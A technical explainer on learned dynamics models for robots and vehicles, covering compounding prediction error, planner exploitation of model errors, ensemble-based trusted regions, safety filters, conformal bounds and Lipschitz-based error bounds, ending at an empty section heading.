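# Knowing where a learned dynamics model can be trusted before acting on it

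## What a learned dynamics model is and what it takes to act on one

A dynamics model is a function that predicts a system's next state from its current state and the action applied to it. Engineers can derive this function from physics. A learned dynamics model is instead fitted to data recorded from a machine in operation, which consist of many examples of a state, an action and the state that followed. The fitted function is today usually a neural network. Robots and vehicles use these models to compare possible actions before taking any of them. Researchers call the model a world model when its data are rich observations such as camera images and it predicts either video or a compressed internal representation (a latent state).

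A learned dynamics model is accurate in only some of the situations a machine may encounter, mostly those that resemble its training data. A machine that acts on the model's predictions needs an estimate of where the model is accurate, because a wrong prediction looks like a right one until the machine has acted on it.

The state of a car on a wet road can be described by five numbers: two position coordinates, heading, speed and rate of turn. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on safe control, uses the same five for its car. The car's action is a steering command together with throttle or brake. Suppose engineers fit a model to three weeks of driving in steady rain by one careful driver, who never took a bend faster than 60 km/h.

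### One-step error and compounding

Model error is the difference between the true next state and the predicted one. If the car ends up 4 cm further left than the model predicted a tenth of a second earlier, the model error for that step is 4 cm in that coordinate. An error that small hardly matters for a single step, but a planner has to predict further ahead. To cover two seconds, it chains twenty predictions into a rollout, using each predicted state as the input to the next prediction. The second prediction therefore starts from a state that is already slightly wrong and adds its own error.

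How bad this can get depends on the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit change of its input. If the constant is K, an error of size e in the input becomes an error of at most Ke in the output, plus whatever new error the step adds. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a bound on the error after n steps:

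$$\delta(n) \le \Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1})$$

Here Δ is the largest one-step error, and K is the smaller of the model's and the true system's Lipschitz constants. Over twenty steps, K = 0.9 allows the error to grow to about 9 times Δ, K = 1 allows 20 times, and K = 1.1 allows 57 times. For deterministic linear models, no smaller bound is possible.

Experiments agree with the formula for both stable and unstable systems. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained networks on simple simulated systems whose stability they set with one number, the factor by which a deviation shrinks or grows at each step. In clearly stable systems, the prediction error soon settled at a steady value. Near the edge of stability, accuracy fell quickly, and beyond it the errors diverged so fast that computing them became intractable.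 The common description of errors as growing without limit therefore fits unstable systems, such as a car that has begun to spin, much better than stable ones, such as a car driving steadily in its lane.

However, the bound from Asadi and colleagues requires the one-step error to stay below Δ for every state and action. Nobody can measure that for the wet-road model, which has no data on bends above 60 km/h. Shorter rollouts and planning that accounts for uncertainty both help, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists them among remedies that don't eliminate the problem.

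### Why planning finds the errors

A planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. Call the amount by which the predicted cost falls short of the true cost the model's optimism at that plan. Then

predicted cost = true cost − optimism,

and a search can lower the left-hand side in two ways. It can find a better plan, or it can find a plan about which the model is more wrong in the favourable direction. Nothing in the search separates the two. In the wet-road case the network has to extrapolate above 60 km/h, and if it happens to extrapolate too much grip at 90, then a fast line through the bend will look excellent. A planner that tries thousands of lines will probably come across it. Researchers call this model exploitation.

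Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *CriticJEPA* with a simulated robot in a maze. They held a world model fixed, let a planner improve its actions by gradient steps, and executed the plans from 720 saved states to see where the robot ended up. The true distance to the goal, measured in the model's latent space, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, and was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7.

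The same model also ranked sets of eight candidate plans. When the plans were action sequences from the training data, it picked the best one 27 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for chance. When the plans came from long searches, it picked the best one 12 per cent of the time. The weights were identical in both tests, so the model's usefulness depends heavily on which actions it has to evaluate.

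Searching longer for a plan with a low predicted cost can make the plan worse. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a standard planner that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around those, and repeats this 30 times. They executed the current plan after every round on a task that involved steering through a door between two rooms. Success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then dropped to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 64 of the 122 problems that the planner had solved at some round.

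Forbidding actions outside the range of the training data lowered the loss from 52 to 37 per cent of the solved problems. Many of the bad plans therefore combined actions within that range in a sequence that the model mispredicted. Tian and colleagues also tried to tell bad plans from good ones using several scores computed from the predicted future, including its distance from the training data, but these did little better than chance.

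This does not hold for every planner. Tian and colleagues tried thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and six of them lost at most 8 per cent of the problems they had solved. On the door task, the failures were partly due to faulty position labels in the published training data, which the bad plans exploited.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversal, in which one policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. It proves that in systems with finitely many states and actions, if the available policies can vary continuously, an imperfect model either ranks all of them in their true order or reverses some pair, except in degenerate cases where all policies score the same. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies does not rule out reversals.

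One can limit the size of the reversal. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the model's probability and the true probability of any next outcome. If the planning horizon is at most 1 + 1/√δ steps, no reversal can exceed one unit of reward in both the model and reality. This horizon is 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for δ = 0.0001, so reducing δ by a factor of 100 makes it about nine times longer.

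Control theorists were already writing about uncertain models and the policies that exploit them in the 1990s. The terms "model bias" and "compounding error" entered machine learning around 2011, and "model exploitation" became common only after 2018. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) offered an influential answer in *When to Trust Your Model*. They started many short rollouts from states the machine had really visited, so that errors had little time to build up. Methods that penalise or avoid uncertain regions followed in 2020.

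### The trusted region, the gate and the fallback

Short rollouts limit how long a planner relies on the model, but they also make the planner short-sighted. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) point this out in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* and prefer to limit where the planner relies on the model. The trusted region is the set of state-action pairs for which someone believes, or has proved, that the model error stays below a stated bound. Specifying states alone is not enough, because the wet-road data may cover 50 km/h on a gentle bend very well but contain nothing about full steering lock at that speed.

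Frauenknecht and colleagues define the trusted region by a threshold on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data rather than from randomness in the system (aleatoric uncertainty). They estimate it from the disagreement among several separately trained networks. A rollout stops when it leaves the region. It also stops when too much uncertainty has accumulated, even if every step stayed inside the region.

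Any such region is an estimate, because checking it exactly would require the true dynamics, and the model would be unnecessary if those were known. The car acts on false predictions if the estimate is too large, and drives slowly on roads it could have driven normally if it is too small.

Using the region to control behaviour requires a gate, a rule that lets a proposed action through or blocks it. An alarm alone is not enough. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Barak Or, 2026) states explicitly that the absence of an alarm neither certifies safety nor authorises the action. The paper compared alarm scores on recordings of a simulated pushing task, after altering either the positions or the commands in 5,250 short sequences. Disagreement with a learned dynamics model separated the altered sequences from 700 untouched ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.982 on a scale where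 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score for how unusual the movement looked compared with recorded behaviour reached 0.592. The test favours the disagreement score because every alteration broke the link between position and command, but the two scores do measure different things.

Every gate also needs a fallback policy, the behaviour that takes over when it blocks an action, because a car at 80 km/h, for example, cannot do nothing. Wang and colleagues describe the full arrangement, called a safety filter, as a monitor that checks the planned action, a fallback policy, and a rule for how the fallback replaces the planned action. They cite a theorem that the system stays safe at every later step, with two main conditions. The system must start in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, and the filter must reject every action that fails the monitor, while the fallback itself passes.

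If the gate blocks an action because the learned model's prediction is untrustworthy, a fallback that relies on the same model in the same place is untrustworthy too. So the fallback has to be based on something else, perhaps a crude physical model that assumes the worst grip a wet road can offer, or testing on the machine. For the car, the fallback might be to brake gently in a straight line. That works before the bend but not in the middle of it, so the gate has to act while the car still has room to brake.

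### Reachable sets, safety values and barriers

Control theory has long studied how much margin is left, and three of its tools recur in almost every method for acting safely on a learned model.

A reachable set contains all the states the system could be in at a given time, given its possible starting states and errors. One second ahead, the wet car could be anywhere in some patch of road, and the patch grows with the error allowed per step. If no patch along the way touches the verge, the car stays on the road under any of the allowed errors. One can also compute backwards from failure to find the present states from which the car will leave the road however it is driven.

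The safety value function gives a numerical answer to that backward question. The margin is the car's distance from the edge of the road, and it is negative once the car has left the road. The value of a state is the smallest margin the car will ever have from there on if it drives as well as possible. Two cars may both be 2 m from the edge, one at 30 km/h with a value of 1.5 m, the other heading outwards at 110 km/h with a value of −0.5 m. The second is still on the road but will leave it however well it is driven, a situation that *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes as "doomed". The computation also yields the best actions, which can serve as the fallback. A filter can let the planner act until the value gets close to zero and then take over completely. Wang and colleagues warn that this can make the machine jerk back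 and forth if the planner keeps pushing towards the limit.

A barrier function h gives a gentler rule. It is non-negative on the safe set, and at every moment the action must keep h from falling faster than a fixed multiple γ of its current value. Suppose for simplicity that the controller sets the car's sideways speed directly, that h is the distance to the edge, and that γ is 0.5 per second. The car may then drift outwards at up to 1 m/s when it is 2 m from the edge, at up to 0.1 m/s when it is 20 cm away, and not at all at the edge. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the planned one.

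These safety values are computed from the dynamics model, so if the model is wrong, they may not hold for the real car. One remedy is to include the model's error in the barrier condition, as *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) does. If the true sideways speed may differ from the predicted one by up to 0.3 m/s, the car at 2 m may drift outwards at a predicted 0.7 m/s at most, and at 20 cm it must already be moving inwards at a predicted 0.2 m/s at least. The car's safety then depends on the 0.3 m/s error bound, which has to be supplied separately.

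### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the most popular way to get such a figure from data. It turns past errors into an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with the split version, which for the wet car goes like this:

1. The engineers divide their recordings into two parts and fit the model to one of them.
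2. They run the model on the other part, the calibration data, and write down the size of each error. Say there are 99.
3. They choose a level, here 90 per cent, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The rule is to multiply the level by the number of errors plus one and round up: 0.9 × 100 = 90. They take the 90th smallest error.
4. If that error is 12 cm, the bound for the next prediction is 12 cm either way.

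This works because the new, still unknown error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old ones, as long as nothing sets it apart from them. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of falling among the lowest 90. This reasoning doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so the bound is still valid for a very inaccurate model, though it will be wide.

Calibration and test data are exchangeable if reordering them together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, but successive moments of a single drive usually are not, because conditions change along the way, for example when the rain gets heavier or the tyres warm up.

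High-percentage bounds, which matter for safety, need many calibration errors. With 99 errors, a 99 per cent bound is the largest error on record. A 99.9 per cent bound would need the 100th smallest of those 99 errors, which doesn't exist, so the method returns an infinite bound. A finite bound at that level requires at least 999 calibration errors.

### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the training data and the one the machine encounters in operation. Different kinds of shift need different defences.

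*New inputs.* The route leads to a hairpin tighter than any in the recordings. The physics hasn't changed, but the car now reaches states and takes actions for which the model has no data. In principle the gate can detect this before the car acts, because the proposed state and action are far from everything recorded.

*Policy-induced shift.* The road stays the same, but a planner replaces the careful driver. Because the model predicts enough grip, the planner takes the bends faster, so the system's own change of behaviour causes the shift. This can do harm even if no single input is new. Suppose an error bound always holds on gentle stretches and fails half the time in fast bends. It holds 99 per cent of the time for a driver who spends 2 per cent of the time in fast bends, but only 75 per cent of the time for a planner that spends half its time there. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain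 that measuring the errors again does not solve the problem, because the error bound shapes the controller, the controller determines where the system goes, and where it goes determines the errors used to compute the bound.

*Dynamics change.* Suppose a car enters a familiar bend at 50 km/h with a familiar steering angle, but water on the road makes the tyres lose contact with the asphalt and the car runs wide. The same state and action now lead to a different outcome. A check that looks only at the state and action cannot detect this, and networks trained on the old data may all agree on a prediction that is now wrong. The first evidence comes after the car has acted and ended up somewhere the model did not predict, so some methods adjust the bound using errors observed while driving.

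Whether something counts as a new input or a dynamics change depends on what the engineers put into the state. If the car measures water depth, deep water is an unfamiliar input, and a gate can react to it in advance. Without that sensor, deep water is a dynamics change.

Each of these shifts can break exchangeability, so plain split conformal prediction no longer guarantees its bound after one occurs. The bound may still hold by chance or because it is wide enough.

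### Questions to put to a guarantee

Papers in this field use the word "guarantee" for quite different promises, and a few questions sort them out.

An error bound can be guaranteed for a single step or for a whole trajectory. A bound that holds 90 per cent of the time at each step will hold through all twenty steps of a rollout only 12 per cent of the time if the misses are independent. Guaranteeing 90 per cent over twenty steps without assuming independence requires 99.5 per cent at each step, and therefore at least 199 calibration errors. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this by recording only the largest error along each trajectory, but each calibration point then requires a complete drive.

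*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes marginal coverage, the probability that the bound holds averaged over all situations, from conditional coverage, the probability that it holds in the current situation. Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, but the gate has to decide whether to trust the model in the current situation. If nine tenths of the driving is on straights, a bound that always holds on straights and never holds in bends still has 90 per cent marginal coverage.

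A guarantee about model error is different from a guarantee about safety. A model can predict with perfect accuracy that a car will leave the road, while an error of half a metre is harmless in an empty car park. Showing that bounded error makes a system safe requires a further argument, using a reachable set, a value function or a barrier, and usually a fallback that works.

The compounding bound requires a limit on the one-step error that holds everywhere, conformal prediction requires exchangeability, and the safety filter requires the system to start in a state its fallback can handle. Engineers can test some of these assumptions, for instance by trying the fallback on a skid pad, but they can't establish from records of past driving whether the next kilometre of road has the same grip as the last one.

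## Ensembles that mark where a model of measured state is reliable

A simple way to estimate the trusted region is to train several networks on the same recordings and compare their predictions. Where the recordings contain many similar examples, every network has to fit them, so the predictions are nearly equal. Where there are no similar examples, each network extrapolates from its own random starting weights, and the predictions usually diverge. For the wet-road car, the predictions should be close for a gentle bend at 50 km/h and further apart for a sharp one at 90 km/h. The networks together are called an ensemble, each network is a member, and the spread of their predictions is the ensemble disagreement. Most of the evidence for this method comes from measured states, such as positions, speeds and joint angles.

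### From random members to a measure of disagreement

The basic design is the probabilistic ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. Each member predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution over the next state. The variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and differences between the members' means represent epistemic uncertainty.

Three older methods used such ensembles. PETS (2018) planned with them and picked a random member for each step of a rollout, so rollouts spread out wherever the members differed. MBPO (Janner et al., 2019) kept its rollouts short. MOPO (2020) learned from a fixed set of recordings and subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew with the model's uncertainty. The penalty discourages entering uncertain regions but does not prevent it, because a large enough predicted reward still outweighs the penalty.

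Drawing members at random also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed on a toy system that rollouts in the style of PETS soon spread far more widely than the real system does. Their alternative, Infoprop, separates the two at every step. For a single coordinate it works like this:

1. Combine the members' distributions into one, giving more weight to members that predict less noise. The variance of the result, a, estimates the system's own randomness.
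2. Compute d, the average squared distance of the members' means from the combined mean. This is the disagreement.
3. Treat a prediction drawn from the ensemble as a noisy measurement of what the real system would have done. The variance that remains after this measurement is

$$v = \frac{a\,d}{a+d}$$

Infoprop then converts v into an entropy, a measure of missing information in bits. If the ensemble members agree perfectly, d and v are zero and no information is missing.

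Suppose the members estimate that the random part of the car's sideways movement has a standard deviation of 3 cm, so a = 9. In the gentle bend, their means have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, which gives v = 0.24, or a remaining uncertainty of about 0.5 cm. In the fast bend, the means have a standard deviation of 4 cm, which gives v = 5.8, or a remaining uncertainty of 2.4 cm, about 2.3 bits worse than in the gentle bend.

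Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used another measure, the average divergence between each member's distribution and that of the whole ensemble, and a 2024 predecessor of Infoprop compared the members in pairs. All these measures use only the members' predictions.

On a simulated one-legged hopper, Infoprop's rollouts ran for up to 100 steps and stayed close to the recorded data. MBPO's rollouts spread widely even though they ran for only 11 steps.

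### How Dyna-SAuR turns disagreement into a filter

Infoprop uses disagreement to decide which simulated data to learn from. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) use disagreement to train a safety filter, which then controls what the machine may do. They test this method, Dyna-SAuR, on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart balancing a pole must reach a goal at position 4.1 without running off the track, which ends at 4.8, or letting the pole lean more than 0.42 radians (24 degrees). The state consists of four numbers and the action of one. In Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state numbers and six action numbers must neither fall nor jump too high.

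The ensemble has seven members, each with four hidden layers of 200 neurons. Each training step picks one member and 256 recorded transitions at random, then adjusts that member's weights to make the recorded next states more probable under its prediction. The members therefore share the same data and design, and differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they see the data.

After each retraining, the Infoprop rule computes the entropy of every recorded transition. On CartPole, the threshold is the 99th percentile of these values. A state-action pair belongs to the "sufficiently certain set" if its entropy is no higher than the threshold. Each coordinate has its own threshold, and a rollout ends when the entropy of any coordinate exceeds its threshold.

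This threshold admits 99 per cent of the recorded transitions in each coordinate, however inaccurate the model is, and it rises if the members disagree more on all the data. The procedure does not compare predictions with a permitted error in centimetres, so the certain set is a trusted region only in the weaker sense that someone believes the error is small inside it.

The filter is another network, trained entirely on rollouts of the learned model. For each state, it outputs a boundary that separates allowed actions from forbidden ones. It replaces any forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. In CartPole, where the action is a force between −1 and 1, the filter shortens that interval, for example to forces of at least 0.5 when the cart needs a hard push to the right.

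The filter receives one point for every step on which the system is both safe and inside the certain set. If the system becomes unsafe or leaves the certain set, the filter loses 100 points and the rollout ends, so entering an uncertain region counts as a failure just as dropping the pole does. A small penalty on restrictive boundaries keeps the filter from forbidding nearly everything.

The filter must also handle policy-induced shift, because the policy it will supervise doesn't exist when the filter is trained. Eisele and colleagues train it against pure noise half the time and against the previous policy with added noise the rest of the time. This exposes the filter to a wide range of proposed actions, though it can't cover every policy that might follow.

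The control policy then acts in the real environment (here the simulator) under the filter's supervision for 40,000 steps. The ensemble trains on the original recordings plus these steps, and a new filter starts from scratch. States near the old edge of the certain set now have data around them, so the ensemble members agree there and the edge moves outwards.

During these 40,000 steps, Dyna-SAuR doesn't compute the ensemble's disagreement for an action before taking it. The filter network alone determines the action, using what it learned in the model. Dyna-SAuR also has no separate fallback, since it doesn't use the controllers that produced the initial data. If an outside push took the machine out of the certain set, the filter would have to choose an action in a region where its training rollouts had always ended.

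### The CartPole check

All of this depends on the model being accurate inside the certain set. One can test that directly in a simulator, where the true next state is available for any state and action. Eisele and colleagues did so with the models from the first five iterations of one CartPole training run.

They placed an 81 by 81 grid of states on each of two slices through the four-dimensional state space. One slice varied the cart's position and velocity with the pole upright and at rest. The other varied the pole's angle and angular velocity with the cart at rest in the centre. The slices extended to the failure limits for position and angle, and to the 99.5 per cent quantile of the velocities seen in training. In every grid state, they applied the same 32 random actions to the simulator and the model. They recorded whether each state-action pair belonged to the certain set and how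 far the model's mean prediction was from the true next state. This gave about 210,000 pairs per slice, and 2.1 million comparisons across both slices and all five models.

Every pair inside the certain set had an error below 0.01. The region where the error, averaged over the 32 actions, stayed below 0.01 was considerably larger than the certain set and contained it in all five iterations. The certain set also expanded as data came in. Disagreement was therefore a conservative criterion here. It excluded many states where the model was accurate, and the check found no states where it marked an inaccurate model as reliable.

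This is good and unusually direct evidence for CartPole, but it covers only single steps, while the filter learns from rollouts with an effective horizon of about 100 steps. Under the compounding bound of Asadi and colleagues, with K = 1, a hundred errors of 0.01 could add up to 1.0, more than twice the lean the pole is allowed. That is the worst case. The real errors may be much smaller or partly cancel, but the check doesn't measure them. It also leaves out states in which the cart and the pole both move fast. A grid this fine over all four dimensions would have 43 million states, and no such grid is possible for Walker's 17 dimensions.

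The simulator was also the one that had produced the training data. If the pole had been made heavier, the seven members' predictions would still have agreed with one another, because all seven had learned the dynamics of the original pole, so their agreement would not have revealed the change.

### Failures and returns

In ten training runs with different random seeds, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run on CartPole. On both tasks it had at most a hundredth as many failures as each of three other methods: PPO-Lagrangian, which only keeps failures low on average; DH-RL, which learns a similar filter by interacting directly with the simulator; and Infoprop without a filter.

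Safety reduced performance somewhat, as Infoprop without a filter had the highest returns on both tasks. Among the methods designed for safety, Dyna-SAuR had the highest returns on CartPole and about the same returns as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. Its CartPole returns rose over the iterations as the certain set grew towards the goal, which lay far outside the initial data. Its Walker returns were good from the start but stagnated, which Eisele and colleagues take as a sign that the set is hard to expand in high dimensions.

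The failure counts exclude failures during the initial data collection, which had no safety constraints. CartPole needed 30,000 steps of initial data. Walker needed 4 million, a hundred times what one later iteration adds, because the filter has to evaluate large parts of a six-dimensional action space in every state. The team collected the steps with a stabilising controller, adding noise and replacing every second action with a random one. On a real two-legged robot, this phase might well be the most dangerous. Logged data from another source could replace it if they cover the actions as densely.

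It is also hard to tell how much of the safety comes from the certain set, because Eisele and colleagues removed several parts of the method in turn but not the requirement to stay certain. Of the parts they removed, the way the filter describes its boundary mattered most.

### A filter that plans at every step

A comparison of two other filters comes closer to isolating that requirement. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, which solves an optimisation problem before each action instead of training a filter network. It searches for a short sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, keeps the predicted states within the safety limits and ends in a set of states where the system can remain safe. Every step of the plan must also lie in the certain set.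 UPSi measures certainty by the ratio a/(a + d), which is 1 when the members agree perfectly and near 0 when they disagree strongly. The threshold was 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the task. In the wet-road example, the gentle bend scores 0.97 and the fast one 0.36.

An earlier filter, XMPSC, also plans with an ensemble but has no certainty requirement. UPSi violated the safety limits less often than XMPSC during training, most clearly on a cart-pole task and a simulated drone. On the cart-pole, UPSi failed to find a plan in 0.75 per cent of steps, compared with 7.15 per cent for XMPSC. Frauenknecht and colleagues think the certainty requirement probably explains the difference, because a planner without it can exploit the model's errors. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the filters also differ in other ways, including the solver.

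Under stated assumptions, UPSi's predicted sets provably contain every state the real system can reach. The version tested on these tasks leaves out several terms that the proof needs, and Frauenknecht and colleagues say that this breaks the formal guarantee. When the solver finds no plan, the filter continues with the last valid one, and once that runs out it lets the proposed action through unfiltered. The filter is also far too slow for a drone in flight, taking 10 to 26 seconds per decision on the drone task, compared with 0.04 to 0.1 seconds on a simple pendulum.

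Dyna-SAuR's filter needs little computation once trained, but it has no such theorem, and Frauenknecht and colleagues state in their position paper that it gives no rigorous guarantees. The claim that it maintains safety with high probability over a limited horizon applies to the learned model, and holds for the real system only as far as the model is accurate throughout the certain set.

### When the members agree and are wrong

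Suppose five ensemble members predict how far a car will slide sideways in a bend: 1.00, 1.02, 0.98, 1.01 and 0.99 metres. The car slides 1.5 metres. The predictions have a standard deviation of 1.4 cm, but their mean of 1.00 metres is wrong by 50 cm, so the error is about 35 times the disagreement between members.

A standard identity shows where the error went. For E members with predictions μₑ, mean μ̄ and true value y,

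$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}(\mu_e-y)^2 = (\bar\mu-y)^2 + \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2$$

The left side is the members' average squared error, here 0.2502. On the right, the first term is the error they share, 0.25, and the second is their disagreement, 0.0002. Measuring disagreement therefore captures less than a thousandth of the total in this case.

This prediction would pass the certainty tests. If the members estimate the random part of the slide at 10 cm, UPSi's ratio is 0.98, well above its strictest threshold. Infoprop's remaining variance v cannot exceed d for any value of a, so a shared error can't raise it.

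Several causes can produce a shared error:

- *Something missing from the state.* Without a depth sensor, members trained on shallow water all predict the same slide for deep water.
- *Faulty recordings.* A position sensor with a constant offset teaches all members the same offset.
- *A model that is too simple.* *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this model inadequacy: even the best-fitting parameters give inaccurate predictions. More data then makes disagreement more misleading, because the members converge on the same wrong answer.
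- *Similar extrapolation.* Networks with the same design and training procedure may continue a trend in the same way beyond the data, for instance by predicting that the tyres grip at 90 km/h as they did at 60.

Adding more ensemble members of the same design doesn't help with any of these problems. Mixing different designs may help with the last two, but not with missing or faulty data.

The members' own variance estimates can reveal some model inadequacy, because a member that can't fit the data predicts a larger variance to account for the misfit. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, found that a network trained to predict its own variance detects errors of this kind that methods aimed at parameter uncertainty miss. Infoprop and UPSi, though, treat the predicted variance as randomness in the system, and in UPSi's ratio a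 larger predicted variance makes the prediction look more certain.

No general theorem can bound the error by the disagreement. In the example, if the car had slid 15 metres, the five predictions and their spread would be the same, but the error would be 14 metres. Any bound needs a further assumption that relates the ensemble members to the real system. Infoprop and UPSi's theorem both assume that the ensemble's average prediction has negligible bias inside the certain set. Frauenknecht and colleagues expect this to hold if the networks are flexible enough. Flexibility addresses the third cause on the list but not the first two. The method also can't use the certain set to find where the assumption fails, because that set is defined by low disagreement.

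### What speaks for disagreement

In low-dimensional measured states, disagreement has nevertheless tracked error well enough to be useful. The CartPole check is the most direct evidence. In a hardware experiment, the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over without constant correction, learned to race using Infoprop rollouts. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that after 11 minutes of real driving, it clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a model. A policy trained on badly wrong predictions would probably not have done so well, but the experiment tested the quality of the training data, not a gate.

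The method also suits such systems because a few sensors measure everything that matters for the next step and the networks are large compared with the physics they have to learn. The main source of error is then lack of data, which ensemble disagreement detects. The evidence is weaker for states computed from images. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that, for these states, disagreement doesn't reliably reflect the error accumulated over long rollouts.

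Disagreement also takes little computation to measure. The model already uses the ensemble's members to predict, so computing their spread adds only a few arithmetic operations. It requires no held-out data or Lipschitz constant, and the result is available before the machine acts. This makes disagreement a reasonable first safeguard against new inputs.

How far to rely on ensemble disagreement depends on the consequences of a wrong prediction. If disagreement is used only to select simulated rollouts for training, an error shared by all the ensemble's members adds some bad data, which later driving may correct. The same error can put a real car off the road if disagreement is used to decide whether the car enters a bend at 90 km/h. For that decision, the ensemble needs an error bound checked against real outcomes, for instance by conformal calibration, and a fallback that doesn't depend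 on the ensemble's predictions.

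## Trusted regions derived from a bound on how fast the error can change

Ensemble disagreement bounds the model error only if a further assumption connects the ensemble to the real system. One such assumption is that the error changes gradually, so a model that is off by 2 cm in one situation can't be off by 2 m in a nearly identical one. Engineers who know the error at a recorded state and action, and how fast it can change, can bound it at every nearby state and action. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) builds a complete planning method on this bound.

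### From recorded errors to a trusted region

Let z stand for a state and action together, f(z) for the true next state and g(z) for the model's prediction. The error is e(z) = f(z) − g(z), and L is the Lipschitz constant of this error. L can be small even for a system that reacts sharply, provided the model reproduces the sharp reactions. For any recorded pair z₀, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|e(z)\| \le \|e(z_0)\| + \|e(z)-e(z_0)\| \le \|e(z_0)\| + L\,\|z-z_0\|$$

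Suppose the model's error at a recorded pair is 0.02, the new pair is 0.1 away, and L is 1.5. The error at the new pair is then at most 0.02 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.17. At a distance of 0.01, the bound would be only 0.035. Every recorded pair gives a valid bound, so one can take the smallest, which doesn't always come from the nearest pair. For example, a recorded pair 0.11 away with an error of 0.001 gives a slightly lower bound of 0.166.

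Knuth and colleagues discard recorded pairs with unusually large errors and draw a ball of radius r around each of the others. Together, the balls form the trusted region. Inside it, the error is at most

$$\varepsilon = L\,b + e_{\max}$$

where b is the greatest distance from any point of the region to the nearest recorded pair, and e_max is the largest error among the recorded pairs in the region. Unlike Dyna-SAuR's certain set, this region comes with a limit on the error in the units of the state, which a collision check can use directly.

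### Keeping the robot inside the region

The planner grows a tree of possible trajectories. From a state already in the tree, it tries random actions, predicts each result with the model, and adds a step only if it passes several checks. The planned state-action pair must lie at least ε inside the trusted region, because the real robot may end up as far as ε from the planned state. Any planned pair within r − ε of a recorded pair meets this condition.

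The radius r must be larger than the error bound ε, which is guaranteed if L is below 1 and r is greater than e_max/(1 − L). With L = 0.5 and e_max = 0.02, a radius of 0.1 keeps ε at or below 0.07, so planned pairs must stay within 0.03 of a recorded one. With L = 1.5, as in the first example, the bound can grow faster than the radius, and the algorithm reports failure.

After each step, the controller measures the actual state and solves for the action that, according to the model, leads from there to the next planned state. The robot misses that state by at most ε, so it stays within ε of the plan at every step. If it simply executed the planned actions, errors would still accumulate. The planner accepts a step only if such a corrective action exists for every state within ε of the plan and no obstacle lies within that distance.

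The correction has to fix every coordinate of the state in a single step, so the robot needs at least as many controls as state coordinates. The planner's margin accounts for drift in the state but not for the corrective action, which also moves the state-action pair. The team's next method subtracts a margin for both.

### Estimating the constant

Nobody knows L in advance, so Knuth and colleagues estimate it from additional samples. They draw a batch of random pairs of points from the region and, for each pair, divide the difference in error between the two points by the distance between them. The largest slope in a batch is usually below L, because the steepest place may lie between the samples. They repeat this for many batches and fit a distribution to the batch maxima. According to extreme value theory, the distribution of such maxima approaches one of three families as the batches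 grow, if it converges at all. If that family is the reverse Weibull, which has a finite upper endpoint, the endpoint is L.

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the maxima are consistent with a reverse Weibull distribution. If they are, L is estimated as the upper endpoint of the fitted distribution plus a margin, chosen so that the estimate exceeds L with probability ρ. For ρ = 0.975, the margin is 1.96 standard errors of the fit.

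Besides L, the method estimates two other Lipschitz constants in the same way, to check that corrective actions exist. One is for the part of the learned model that doesn't depend on the action, and the other is for the part that multiplies the action. If the three estimates use independent samples, all three are high enough with probability ρ³, which is 92.7 per cent for ρ = 0.975.

This confidence doesn't shrink as the robot keeps driving, because the constants describe the model and the system, not a particular trajectory. If all three estimates are high enough, the bound holds at every step of every plan. But an estimate that is too low stays too low and can affect every plan.

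### Tests in simulation

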